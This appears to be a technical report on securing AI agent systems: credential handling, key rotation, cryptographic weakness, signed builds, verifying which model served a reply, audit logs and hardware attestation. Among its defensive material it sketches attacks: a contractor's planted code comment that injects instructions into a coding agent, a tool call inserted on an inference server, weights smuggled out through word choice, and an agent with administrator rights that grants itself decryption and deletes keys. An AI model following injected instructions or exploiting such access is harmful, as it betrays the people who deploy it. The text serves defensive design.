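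The broker also needs to run outside the agent's process. *AgentKernel* observes that even leading tools for governing agents, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, run in the same process as the agents they govern. A broker built this way would keep the token out of the prompt, but malicious code in the same process might still read it from memory.

Under OpenAI's guide, when another company runs the broker, that company is responsible for protecting the stored credentials, and the customer is responsible for limiting what those credentials can do.

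### Exposed secrets in tool servers

Researchers have found many secrets stored outside any vault. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) found MCP servers with API keys for language-model services written directly into their code. One server for working with Excel files contained a readable key for Google's Gemini. Such keys still worked when the researchers found them, and anyone who downloads the code can use them at the owner's expense. Deleting a key from the next version leaves it in every earlier copy, so the owner has to replace it at the provider.

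*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) has the largest sample. It analysed the code of 10,655 MCP servers without running them, using software that traced sensitive data from where a server reads it to places where it could leak. The study found privacy leaks in servers written in every programming language it covered, and its confirmed cases include access tokens, API keys and unencrypted login details. Privacy leaks include more than exposed credentials, so the study's overall rate would overstate the share of servers that leak keys. Code analysis also can't show that anyone has exploited a leak.

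*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested live servers instead. In July 2026, the researchers searched eleven public sources, including certificate records, code repositories and internet scanners, and confirmed about 640 active MCP servers. They audited 414 of these and separately counted the servers whose tools anyone could call without a credential. That is a better measure than the number of servers without OAuth, since some of those may use another form of authentication. The audited servers were equal to about 2% of the more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints that a scan in May had estimated worldwide. The audit also covered only servers that outsiders could find, and internal servers might have weaker or stronger protection.

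None of these methods shows how long a secret has been in use, so a company has to look for old keys in its own systems. Ordinary code scanners can miss keys in agent configurations. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that reads nine MCP configuration formats, including those of Claude Desktop, VS Code and Cursor, and flags sensitive environment variables. Two common security scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, treat the same files as plain data.

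### Changing keys and dividing control

Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule or after a suspected theft. To rotate an encryption key, the key service creates a new version for new data and keeps the old one for reading existing files. Envelope encryption makes this cheap. Suppose the parser project has a million session logs of 5 MB each. If the company replaces the project's key, it can rewrap the data keys and leave the logs alone:

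```
Re-encrypt every log:     1,000,000 × 5 MB      =  5 TB
Rewrap every data key:    1,000,000 × 32 bytes  =  32 MB
```

Rewrapping does not help if an attacker has already unwrapped the data keys. The company then has to re-encrypt the logs with new data keys, and the attacker can still read any copies they took.

Service credentials are easier to rotate when only the broker holds them. The broker can start using a new credential and cancel the old one while the agents continue working. Without a broker, someone has to find every configuration file that contains a copy.

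Some designs make keys harder to rotate. SHADI can calculate an agent's signing key from a person's key material and the agent's name. Anyone with that material can check that the agent's key is the right one, but anyone who steals it can obtain every agent key derived from it. The same inputs always produce the same key, so replacing one agent's key requires a new name or new source material.

Separation of duties prevents one person or program from completing a sensitive operation alone. For example, a security engineer might decide who can use the project's key without being able to decrypt the logs, while the storage service can decrypt them but can't change permissions. Another team can keep the records of key use. Restoring the root key from backup might require three of five designated employees.

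Deleting a key should also require a second person and a waiting period, because destroying the project's key would make every log encrypted under it unreadable. An agent that runs under an administrator's login can get around these controls by giving itself permission to decrypt the logs, reading them and then deleting the key. A company that uses agents to manage its cloud systems should therefore not give the agents' accounts control of the key service.

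### When an attacker can calculate the key

An HSM cannot protect a private key that an attacker can calculate from the public one. An RSA public key contains a very large number, the product of two primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key without access to the HSM.

In September 2026, AI coding agents helped set two factoring records. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports that a team at Cognition used its Devin agent to factor an 862-bit number in about three weeks, with roughly $400,000 worth of computing. Sixteen days later, Weis announced in *RSA-896* (2026) that he had factored an 896-bit number with Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. In both cases, the agents used a known factoring method and adapted existing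 software to run on graphics processors.

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports Weis's conclusion that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets. The scenario-based evaluation estimates that breaking each key would cost $30 million, enough for about 1,000 GPU-years at the price of Cognition's run, or six months on 2,000 GPUs. It also estimates that RSA-2048 is about 100 billion times beyond the reach of ordinary computers.

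At that price, few attackers would bother to break a key that protects one mailbox, but a key that signs updates for thousands of machines is a more attractive target, even if its owner stopped using it years ago. As long as those machines still accept the old key, an attacker who computes the private key can sign a malicious update and backdate it. The owner has to remove the old key from every system that trusts it. Genuine files signed with it need new signatures, or a trusted timestamp from before the key became breakable.

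Short-lived tokens don't solve this problem, because the attacker would break the key that signs them. Replacing that signing key before an attacker could finish breaking it would help, provided services stop accepting the old one. It would not protect encrypted data an attacker has already recorded. In Eisele's example, an RSA key protects the AES key for a file, so a copy saved today becomes readable if someone breaks the RSA key later.

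Key lengths are comparable only within the same type of cryptography. According to Garrett, the usual estimates treat P-256, a 256-bit elliptic-curve method common in certificates and signed tokens, as roughly as strong as 3072-bit RSA. That estimate is now in doubt. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models had helped find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

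Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than experts thought. His reason is that the NSA tells operators to look for these curves but still accepts P-384 and 3072-bit RSA as a base for certificates. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3072-bit RSA. Garrett reports that Chrome will stop trusting P-256 certificates that sign other certificates but will keep trusting 2048-bit RSA ones. Chrome's plan favours Valsorda's interpretation, though it doesn't show what resources an attack would require.

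| Signing key | Position on 5 December 2026 | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-1024 | Within reach of large GPU fleets | Stop trusting it now |
| RSA-2048 | Far beyond known factoring methods | Keep only where older systems require it |
| P-256 and Ed25519 | Suspected weakness, not officially confirmed | Replace, starting with keys that sign other keys |
| RSA-3072 and P-384 | Acceptable to the NSA for now | Use as a stopgap |
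| ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard | Unaffected by the new weaknesses | Use where software and hardware support it |

Garrett says that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256, and that RSA signing is much slower. A company with older TPMs may have to choose between a P-256 key in a chip and a stronger key on a disk. He would still prefer the chip if breaking P-256 is harder than extracting the key from the hardware, but he doesn't know whether it is.

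Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. The new methods may also need replacing one day. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group judged a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature method, to be far from practical, but recommended building systems whose algorithms engineers can replace quickly.

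## How can software, models and outputs be checked for tampering?

AIR Security disclosed a plugin flaw in four coding agents, none of which checked that it had received the version reviewers approved. The usual check uses a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing one character of the plugin changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A harness can therefore hash the plugin it downloaded and compare the result with the hash of the approved version.

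### From a hash to a build record

A hash helps only if the attacker can't replace it too. If the plugin and its hash are on the same web server, an attacker who breaks into it can change both. With a digital signature, the publisher signs the hash with a private key, and the harness checks the signature with a public key it already has. The attacker now needs the publisher's private key as well as access to the server.

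A signature doesn't show how the publisher made the file. Most software goes through a build, in which a server turns source code into the program that people install. An attacker who controls the build server can add malicious code there, and the publisher may sign the result without noticing, because the source code is still clean. Build provenance is a signed record of the build. in-toto, an open framework, gives such records a standard form that ties a statement to the hash of a particular file. For an update to the parser agent's harness, the main contents might be:

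```
file:      harness-2.4.tar.gz, SHA-256 9f3c...
builder:   https://build.example.com
source:    https://code.example.com/example/harness
commit:    4be1...
```

Before installing the update, the developer's computer checks that the file has this hash, that a build service the company trusts signed the record, and that the source is the expected repository. The repository check is easy to forget, but without it an attacker could build a malicious copy of the project on the same service and present a valid record.

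SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) rates how far a build record can be trusted. At Build Level 1 the record exists, but the publisher could have written it by hand. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build's commands. Level 3 is useful with coding agents, because an agent that can edit build scripts can run commands during the build. Those commands could still put bad code into the program, but they couldn't forge the record of where its source came from.

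A model's weights come in many files, sometimes totaling hundreds of gigabytes. Model-signing tools hash each file, list the hashes in a manifest and sign the manifest. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets publishers do this without guarding a long-lived key. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the publisher's account to a new key. The publisher's software signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log and discards the key. Anyone can later check that the expected account made the signature while the certificate was valid. This check detects a swapped weights file, but not a backdoor trained into the model before the publisher signed it.

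A bill of materials lists what a system contains. For an agent, that means the model and perhaps its training datasets, along with ordinary software such as Python and the GPU libraries. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can record all of these. When researchers find a malicious package, a company can search its lists for the agents that use it instead of asking every team. The lists don't block anything, and they go out of date quickly if agents install packages as they work.

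### A public log of signatures

Suppose a thief steals a plugin publisher's key, signs a malicious update and sends it to only one company. The publisher may never find out. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list that its operator can add to but can't secretly edit. If harnesses refuse any update missing from the log, the thief has to put the signature where the publisher can find it.

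The harness doesn't have to download the whole log. The operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree by hashing each one, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The operator signs the root. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                  root
             /            \
         h1234            h5678
        /     \          /     \
      h12     h34      h56     h78
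     /  \    /  \     /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4   h5  h6  h7  h8
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends h4, h12 and h5678. The harness hashes the entry to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, adds h12 to get h1234, and adds h5678 to get the root. If this matches the signed root, the entry is in the log. These three hashes are the inclusion proof. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by only one hash:

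```
2^20 = 1,048,576, so a million entries need 20 hashes
20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes
```

Sending the hashes of all the entries would take 32 MB.

The operator can also prove that today's tree contains every entry from yesterday's in the same order, which rules out unnoticed deletions. But a dishonest operator could show one log to the victim and another to everyone else. To prevent this, independent witnesses sign each root they see, and the harness accepts only roots with enough witness signatures. Publishers also have to check the log, because otherwise the thief's update will stay there unnoticed with a valid inclusion proof.

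### Skills and tool descriptions

Agents also load text that works much like code. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, for a type of task such as releasing a new version of a project. An MCP server sends the model a description of each tool, which the model uses to decide when and how to call it. Changing one sentence in a skill or tool description can change what the agent does. *AgentKernel* lists unverifiable skills and plugins among the supply-chain risks of agents. It adds that operators respond by freezing versions and allowing only tools on a strict list, which keeps their agents out of open marketplaces.

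Hashes and signatures can also be used to check tool descriptions. When the developer approves the connector for the code host, the harness can save a hash of each tool description. If a later description adds an instruction to include configuration files in every draft, the hash won't match, and the harness can ask the developer to approve it again. The harness could instead accept any description signed by the connector's publisher. This would avoid prompts for routine updates, but the developer would be trusting the publisher's future descriptions without reviewing them.

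The harness can hash both the program and the descriptions of a connector on the laptop. It can hash only the descriptions of a remote connector, and the operator can change what the program does with the agent's data without changing them.

### Which model wrote the answer?

A company that downloads a model can check the files against the manifest, but a customer of an inference service receives only text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two risks for that customer: a routing service might substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the stream of tokens. Bugs can have similar effects. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, so that some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

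A substituted model can also be a security problem for an agent. Some models resist prompt injection far better than others, so a company that chose a resistant one could unknowingly lose most of that protection if the provider swapped it for another. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that the results of an outside audit may no longer apply if the provider is running a modified version of the model that was audited.

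In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) evaluated 50 defences and found that none of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a model provider work without the provider's cooperation. Without it, customers can still test the service's outputs statistically, and they can rerun the model themselves if its weights are public.

One cheap test relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. A model asked repeatedly for a random number between 1 and 100 returns certain numbers far too often, and these numbers differ between models. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, put ten such questions to 165 models in four languages, at a total cost of $34.44. An auditor puts the same questions to the suspect service and a trusted one, such as the model maker's own, and measures how much the answers differ.

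With all 40 combinations of question and language, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that it wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. A shorter version with about 120 one-word queries had a rate of 10.6%. How much a failed test means depends on how common substitution is. Bruckner cites an earlier audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models did not match the reference weights. Applied to 1,000 services, the 7.3% error rate gives:

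```
                        If 5% are wrong      If 11 in 31 are wrong
Impostors flagged        50 × 92.7% ≈  46     355 × 92.7% ≈ 329
Genuine ones flagged    950 ×  7.3% ≈  69     645 ×  7.3% ≈  47
Share of flags correct             40%                   87%
```

A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate further. The substitutes in these trials were different models, so a compressed copy of the right model may be harder to detect. The test also doesn't work on models that always reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o-series. A service that passes could still use another model for some of its replies.

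### Running the model again

Anyone with the weights can check a provider's output by running the same prompt and comparing the results. The outputs often differ even when the provider is honest, because rounding in floating-point arithmetic varies with the type of GPU and the number of requests the server is handling at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen-3-235B gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, with random sampling turned off.

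Their own method, Token-DiFR, fixes the randomness and measures the differences that remain. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score. The sampling software then adds random noise and picks the highest total:

```
chosen token = the one with the highest (score + temperature × noise)
```

If the provider and the checker generate the noise from the same seed, they should nearly always pick the same token, and in the experiments they did so more than 98% of the time. When they disagree, the checker measures how much lower the provider's token scored than its own choice. Rounding mostly changes the choice when two tokens have almost the same score, so it usually produces smaller gaps than a different model would. After 300 tokens, the checker could use this measure to distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly.

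The method adds no overhead for the provider. The checker can process the whole reply in one pass, which is faster than generating it. Customers of open-weight models can already run this check by requesting replies with random sampling turned off. Some small changes are harder to catch. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, raising the temperature by 0.1 was difficult to distinguish from the ordinary differences between two types of GPU.

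A shared seed also makes it harder to hide information in a reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who has broken into a provider and wants to smuggle out the model's weights by encoding them in its choice of words. Fixing the seed leaves the attacker very few word choices to use for this.

Activation fingerprints let a checker test whether a provider ran the right model without needing the seed. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer and compresses them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the weights runs the text through the model and compares the values, allowing for rounding. The paper tested this on models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC misses changes as small as 4-bit compression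 because it uses a single threshold for all models, and that their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, detects 4-bit compression within two tokens.

But a fingerprint shows only that someone ran the model over the text, not that the model wrote it. An attacker on the inference server could insert a tool call that deletes the parser's tests, then run the genuine model over the altered reply and attach a genuine fingerprint. A replay with the shared seed has a good chance of exposing the call, because the model would probably have scored those tokens far below its own choices.

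### Proofs that don't require the weights

Customers of a closed model can't rerun the model themselves, but a zero-knowledge proof lets them check its computation. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each reply, it then sends a proof that the committed model produces that output from the given prompt.

The check can be much quicker than the computation because it relies on random tests. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large matrices. To check a claim that A × B = C, a verifier can pick a random vector r and test whether:

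```
A × (B × r)  =  C × r
```

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary matrix multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million. The provider has to commit to C before anyone picks r. If the range of random numbers is also large enough, a wrong C has almost no chance of passing. Proof systems extend this idea to the whole model without giving the verifier the matrices.

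Until recently, proving an inference took too much computation to be practical. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove an inference with Llama-2-7B. In November 2026, Anthropic and several academic partners released FlashProve, which they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and the customer needs about 17 seconds to check it. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

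By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice for the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply but applies a looser standard, according to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling or detect when a provider cuts a reply short.

A Sable proof covers every token, the sampling and the point where the reply stops. Solberg proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is also large, at 135 MiB. Each proof reveals something about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to recover them, so Sable is suitable only for open-weight models.

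Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only integers, because a proof needs a calculation that always gives the same answer. The provider has to serve that version instead of the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The effect on useful work may be smaller, since integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a maths test.

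*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) argues that a proof should cover the model the provider actually runs, including its floating-point rounding. Its design checks random pieces of the computation and accepts small differences. With the default settings, it guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. This is enough to catch a provider that sends requests to a cheaper model, but it may miss an attacker's 40-token tool call in a 1,000-token reply, and the paper explicitly leaves such small changes out of scope. Lowering the thresholds to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The full proofs so far are also for much smaller models, and one for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds.

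*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further in the same direction by having the provider commit to all the model's internal values and reveal only those along a path through the network. On Llama-2-7B, this took milliseconds and produced a proof of about 3.4 MB, but the guarantee is weaker because the customer sees only a small part of the computation.

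With attested hardware, the processor signs a report of the software on the server, and the customer checks the report before sending a prompt. In a paper with Pattern Labs, Anthropic describes using this to show that customers' data is readable only on servers verified as trustworthy. The server runs the model once and doesn't generate a proof, so this adds much less computation than generating one would. But the customer has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to physical and timing attacks. According to Song, the method works only on certain GPUs, and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

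| Method | What it shows | Who can check | Measured cost | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word questions | The service usually answers like the promised model | Anyone with a trusted service to compare | About 120 queries for a 10.6% error rate | 165 commercial models |
| Replay with a shared seed | The promised model would have chosen nearly all these tokens | Anyone with the weights, prompt and seed | Nothing for the provider, one pass for the checker | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
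| TOPLOC fingerprint | The promised model processed this text | Anyone with the weights and prompt | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus one pass | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B |
| FlashProve | By default, one token was the committed model's top choice | Anyone with the commitment | 72 to 94 times normal GPU cost | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B |
| Sable | The committed model produced the whole reply | Anyone with the commitment | 41 to 50 times normal running time | Up to 32B |
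| FlashProve-Next | More than half of the work was correct | Anyone with the commitment | 450 seconds per proof | Full proof on 0.6B |
| Attested hardware | The server loaded the expected software | Anyone who trusts the chip maker | Much less than a proof | Models that run on supported GPUs |

For an open-weight model, occasional replays are the best value. For a closed model, a provider could limit the cost of proofs by proving only a sample of replies. At 72 times the normal cost, proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the bill. The provider would have to commit to each reply before learning which ones to prove. Sampling would soon expose regular substitution, but an attacker who altered a single reply would escape detection 999 times out of 1,000.

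Some researchers have tried to prove an agent's whole run. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) generated a proof of a real coding assistant's run in 99.74 seconds and verified it in 0.28 seconds.

### Recording what the agent did

A proof of inference covers the tool call that the model wrote, but not what happened next. For that, a company needs a record of actions, usually starting with the harness's log. Anyone who can edit the log can delete the evidence, so many systems chain the entries together:

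```
hash 12 = H(entry 12, hash 11)
```

Changing entry 5 changes its hash and every later one, but someone who controls the whole log can recalculate them. The harness can therefore regularly send its latest hash to a system it cannot change, such as a transparency log. An attacker could then rewrite only the entries since the last saved hash without being detected. The outside system never needs to see the prompts, but the harness should still add a random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short entry and confirm the guess by hashing it.

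The harness can't log actions that bypass it, but a signed receipt from the service that did the work can help reveal them. When the parser agent opens its draft, the code host could return a signed record of the request, the agent's identity, the time and the result. If the company later finds a receipt with no matching log entry, someone may have used the agent's credentials outside the harness. Song rejects an inference provider's receipts as proof of honest inference, because the provider would be vouching for itself. The code host's receipt is better evidence about the agent because the harness can't forge it.

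Two recent proposals would standardise evidence about agents. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, developed TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) and gave it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* is an IETF draft by an engineer at Huawei (Messous, 2026).

| | TRACE | IETF draft profile |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | The runtime environment, software, policies, data classifications and tool use | The model's identity and hash, training data, input policy, data retention, permitted APIs and a link to a bill of materials |
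| Main use | Showing afterwards what ran and under which policies | Deciding whether to give an agent access |
| Supporters | AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute | One author |
| Status | Initial specification and reference software, hosted by CoSAI | Version 01 carried an expiry date of 27 August 2026 |

TRACE has more support, but there is little evidence of how many companies use it. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* reports nearly 135,000 downloads of its Python package in ten weeks. Automated test systems can download a package again on every run, so the number of companies using it could be far smaller. TRACE combines existing standards, including SLSA for builds and SPIFFE for identity, which should make it easier to adopt than an entirely new system.

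The draft profile is at a much earlier stage, and in version 01 the section on security considerations is empty. A signed token under this profile can also mix claims backed by very different evidence. Hardware can measure the hash of a model file, but not which countries the training data came from or how carefully the developer protected people's privacy during training. Someone has to assert those facts, and the signature shows only who asserted them. If the agent calls a closed model through an API, Messous recommends including a model identifier that the verifier can match to a statement from the provider. The customer still has to trust the provider about which model is running.

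### When every check passes

These checks would not stop the contractor who plants a comment in the parser's code telling the agent to copy a file from another private repository into its draft. The agent could follow the comment even if the harness has a valid build record, the inference service supplies a complete proof, the log is intact and the code host signs a receipt. All of these checks would pass because the promised model did produce that tool call from that prompt, and the approved harness did send it. Song's *FlashProve-Next* lists the truth of what outside tools return among the things it does not cover, and no proof of inference could guarantee it. The file with the comment may even have a valid signature, since it is a genuine file from the company's own repository.

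Malicious packages can pass in the same way. An attacker can open an account, publish harmful code and obtain a valid Sigstore signature, an accurate build record and a log entry. The signature confirms which account published the package. If the attacker has taken over a respected developer's account, the signature will even match the account the harness expects.

These records are most useful after something has gone wrong. In the contractor's case, investigators could rule out a substituted model and an altered harness, find the comment in the logged prompt and trace it to the change that introduced it. A company can also use signed publication dates to refuse packages released in the past few days, which gives other people time to discover malicious code. Waiting wouldn't have stopped the contractor, because nobody outside the company would have seen the comment.

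## What does a hardware root of trust prove?

When the parser agent's harness checks a plugin's hash, it relies on the kernel to supply the real file. An attacker who has replaced the kernel can show the harness a clean file and then run a different one. Another security program on the same machine would have the same problem, so the checks have to start from something the attacker can't rewrite, usually a small piece of code fixed in a chip at the factory. This is the root of trust, the component whose correctness everyone has to assume.

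### From power-on to the harness

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334) describes a machine that starts in three stages: code in read-only memory (ROM), a bootloader and a kernel. The ROM code runs first. Before it starts the bootloader, it hashes the bootloader and stores the hash where the bootloader can't change it. The bootloader then does the same for the kernel, and the kernel can do the same for the agent's harness. Engineers call each hash a measurement.

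The bootloader records the kernel's hash before the kernel runs, because a malicious kernel could report a false hash for itself. Nothing measures the ROM code, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it.

Measured boot only records a measurement of each boot stage. Secure boot, which many machines also use, checks a signature on each stage and stops the boot if the signature is wrong. With measured boot alone, a machine will start a malicious kernel, and nobody will know unless someone checks the measurements.

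### How a TPM records the sequence

A TPM security chip keeps measurements in registers that software can't overwrite. The rule in Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) lets software only extend a register:

```
new register = H(old register joined with measurement)
```

The register starts at zero. For a bootloader, a kernel and a harness, the three steps are:

```
r1 = H(0  joined with bootloader hash)
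r2 = H(r1 joined with kernel hash)
r3 = H(r2 joined with harness hash)
```

To see the effect with small numbers, suppose the measurements are 12, 45 and 7, and the rule is to multiply the register's old value by 10, add the measurement and keep the remainder after dividing by 97.

| What happened | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 12 | 68 | 8 |
| Altered kernel, measurement 46 instead of 45 | 12 | 69 | 18 |
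| Kernel and harness in the wrong order | 12 | 30 | 54 |

With a real hash function, changing one byte of the kernel changes every later value of the register. The toy rule is easy to run backwards, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256. So malware that starts late can extend the register further, but it can't find a measurement that restores the normal value. The start-up registers return to zero only when the machine restarts, and then the measurements begin again.

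A single final value is awkward to check. If a company approves three bootloaders, four kernels and five versions of the harness, there are 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 correct values. The machine therefore keeps a log of each measurement as well. A checker recalculates the register from the log, and if the result matches the TPM's value, the log is complete and unaltered. The checker then needs only 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 known-good hashes.

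Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM relies on other components to take measurements and send it the values. If the earliest of these components sends a false value, the TPM will record it like any other.

### Secrets that change with the code

Many smaller chips have no TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes an alternative called DICE. DICE gives each layer of software a secret that depends on that layer's code, instead of storing a list of measurements.

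The manufacturer puts a unique secret in each chip. After a reset, only the DICE engine can read it. The engine hashes the first layer of code and combines the two values, for example with HMAC, a hash function that also takes a secret key:

```
layer 1 secret = HMAC(device secret,  H(layer 1 code))
layer 2 secret = HMAC(layer 1 secret, H(layer 2 code))
```

The engine then blocks access to the device secret, erases any traces of it from memory and passes only the new secret to layer 1. In Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, later layers repeat the step, each using the current secret in place of the device secret.

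If malware replaces layer 1, it receives a secret based on its own hash, and it can't calculate the genuine firmware's secret without the device secret. Each layer creates its signing key from its secret, so the malware can't sign as the genuine firmware. A legitimate security patch also changes the secret, so the patched firmware gets a new key and needs a new certificate.

The engine doesn't measure itself. Some manufacturers can update it, normally without changing the secrets. A customer therefore can't detect a bad update from the chip's keys and has to trust the manufacturer's update process.

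### Asking a machine for proof

A machine's measurements are useful to outsiders only if it can report them convincingly. Attestation does this with a signed report. Birkholz and colleagues divide the work of attestation among several roles.

| Role | What it does | Example for the parser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed evidence | The server that runs the agent |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with known-good values | The company's attestation service |
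| Relying party | Decides what to allow | The key service |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware and its signing key | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the known-good values | The chip maker for firmware, the company for its own harness |

An attacker could save a good report on Monday, compromise the server on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses once, and the server's security chip includes the nonce in what it signs. Monday's report contains the wrong number, so the verifier rejects it.

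The nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the signed measurements may be weeks old if the server has not restarted recently. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence.

In the passport method, the server collects a signed result from the verifier and can show it to several services. Alternatively, each service can forward the server's evidence to the verifier, which is the background-check method. The passport method suits an agent that calls many services, because one check covers all of them. But a service may accept an outdated result, so results need a short expiry time.

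### GPUs, network cards and open designs

A server's GPUs and network cards have their own processors and firmware, and a compromised network card could interfere with the agent's traffic while the kernel's measurements remained correct. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines a common way to query such devices.

The server and the device first agree on a protocol version and cryptographic methods. The server fetches the device's certificates, sends a fresh challenge and checks that the device signs it with the right key. It can then request signed measurements of the device's firmware and configuration, and set up an encrypted connection. If the verifier is remote, one component can gather the reports from all the devices and send them together.

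NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several generations of network hardware and a switch for connecting GPUs. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card reports a firmware version, a firmware hash and a hash of the server maker's configuration. The BlueField-3, a network card with its own general-purpose processor, uses DICE to create its keys and SPDM to deliver the certificates.

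SPDM became an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706, in February 2026. Product support lags behind the specification. NVIDIA's network devices introduced attestation with SPDM 1.1, which predates the post-quantum signature standards. The 2025 specification, version 1.4, supports those standards.

SPDM standardises the requests sent to a device, but the device's responses depend on its root of trust, which is often proprietary. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into data-centre processors, including CPUs and GPUs. Placing it inside the main chip makes physical attacks harder, because a reasonably skilled attacker can tamper with the circuit-board wires that a separate security chip relies on.

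Caliptra uses DICE and adds details to its certificates, including whether someone has unlocked the chip's debugging features. Unlocking them can expose customers' data even when all the firmware is genuine. Each certificate also has two signatures, one with P-384 and one with the post-quantum method ML-DSA. If the verifier checks both, a forger has to break both. An owner can also add random values to a new chip, so that a thief who copied the factory secret can't calculate the chip's later keys.

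Because the hardware design, ROM and firmware are public, outsiders can look for mistakes in them. NCC Group (2023), a security company that audited Caliptra, set out to check, among other things, that nobody could make the chip silently drop a measurement. The ROM can hold eight early measurements. If more arrive, the specification requires the chip to disable attestation until the next full restart, because an incomplete report could hide a bad component.

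A buyer can read an open design but can't easily confirm that a particular chip matches it. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package. CHIPS Alliance also lists the possibility that the surrounding chip will send Caliptra false measurements, but gives no countermeasure.

### Who decides which firmware is good?

A verifier can use a signed hash only if it has a set of accepted values to compare it with. This set is the hardware trust baseline. Firmware values usually come from the manufacturer. NVIDIA, for example, publishes ConnectX-7 reference files alongside the matching firmware, with entries only for measurements that affect security. The company running the agents has to supply the values for its own kernel image and harness, which it can take from the signed build records.

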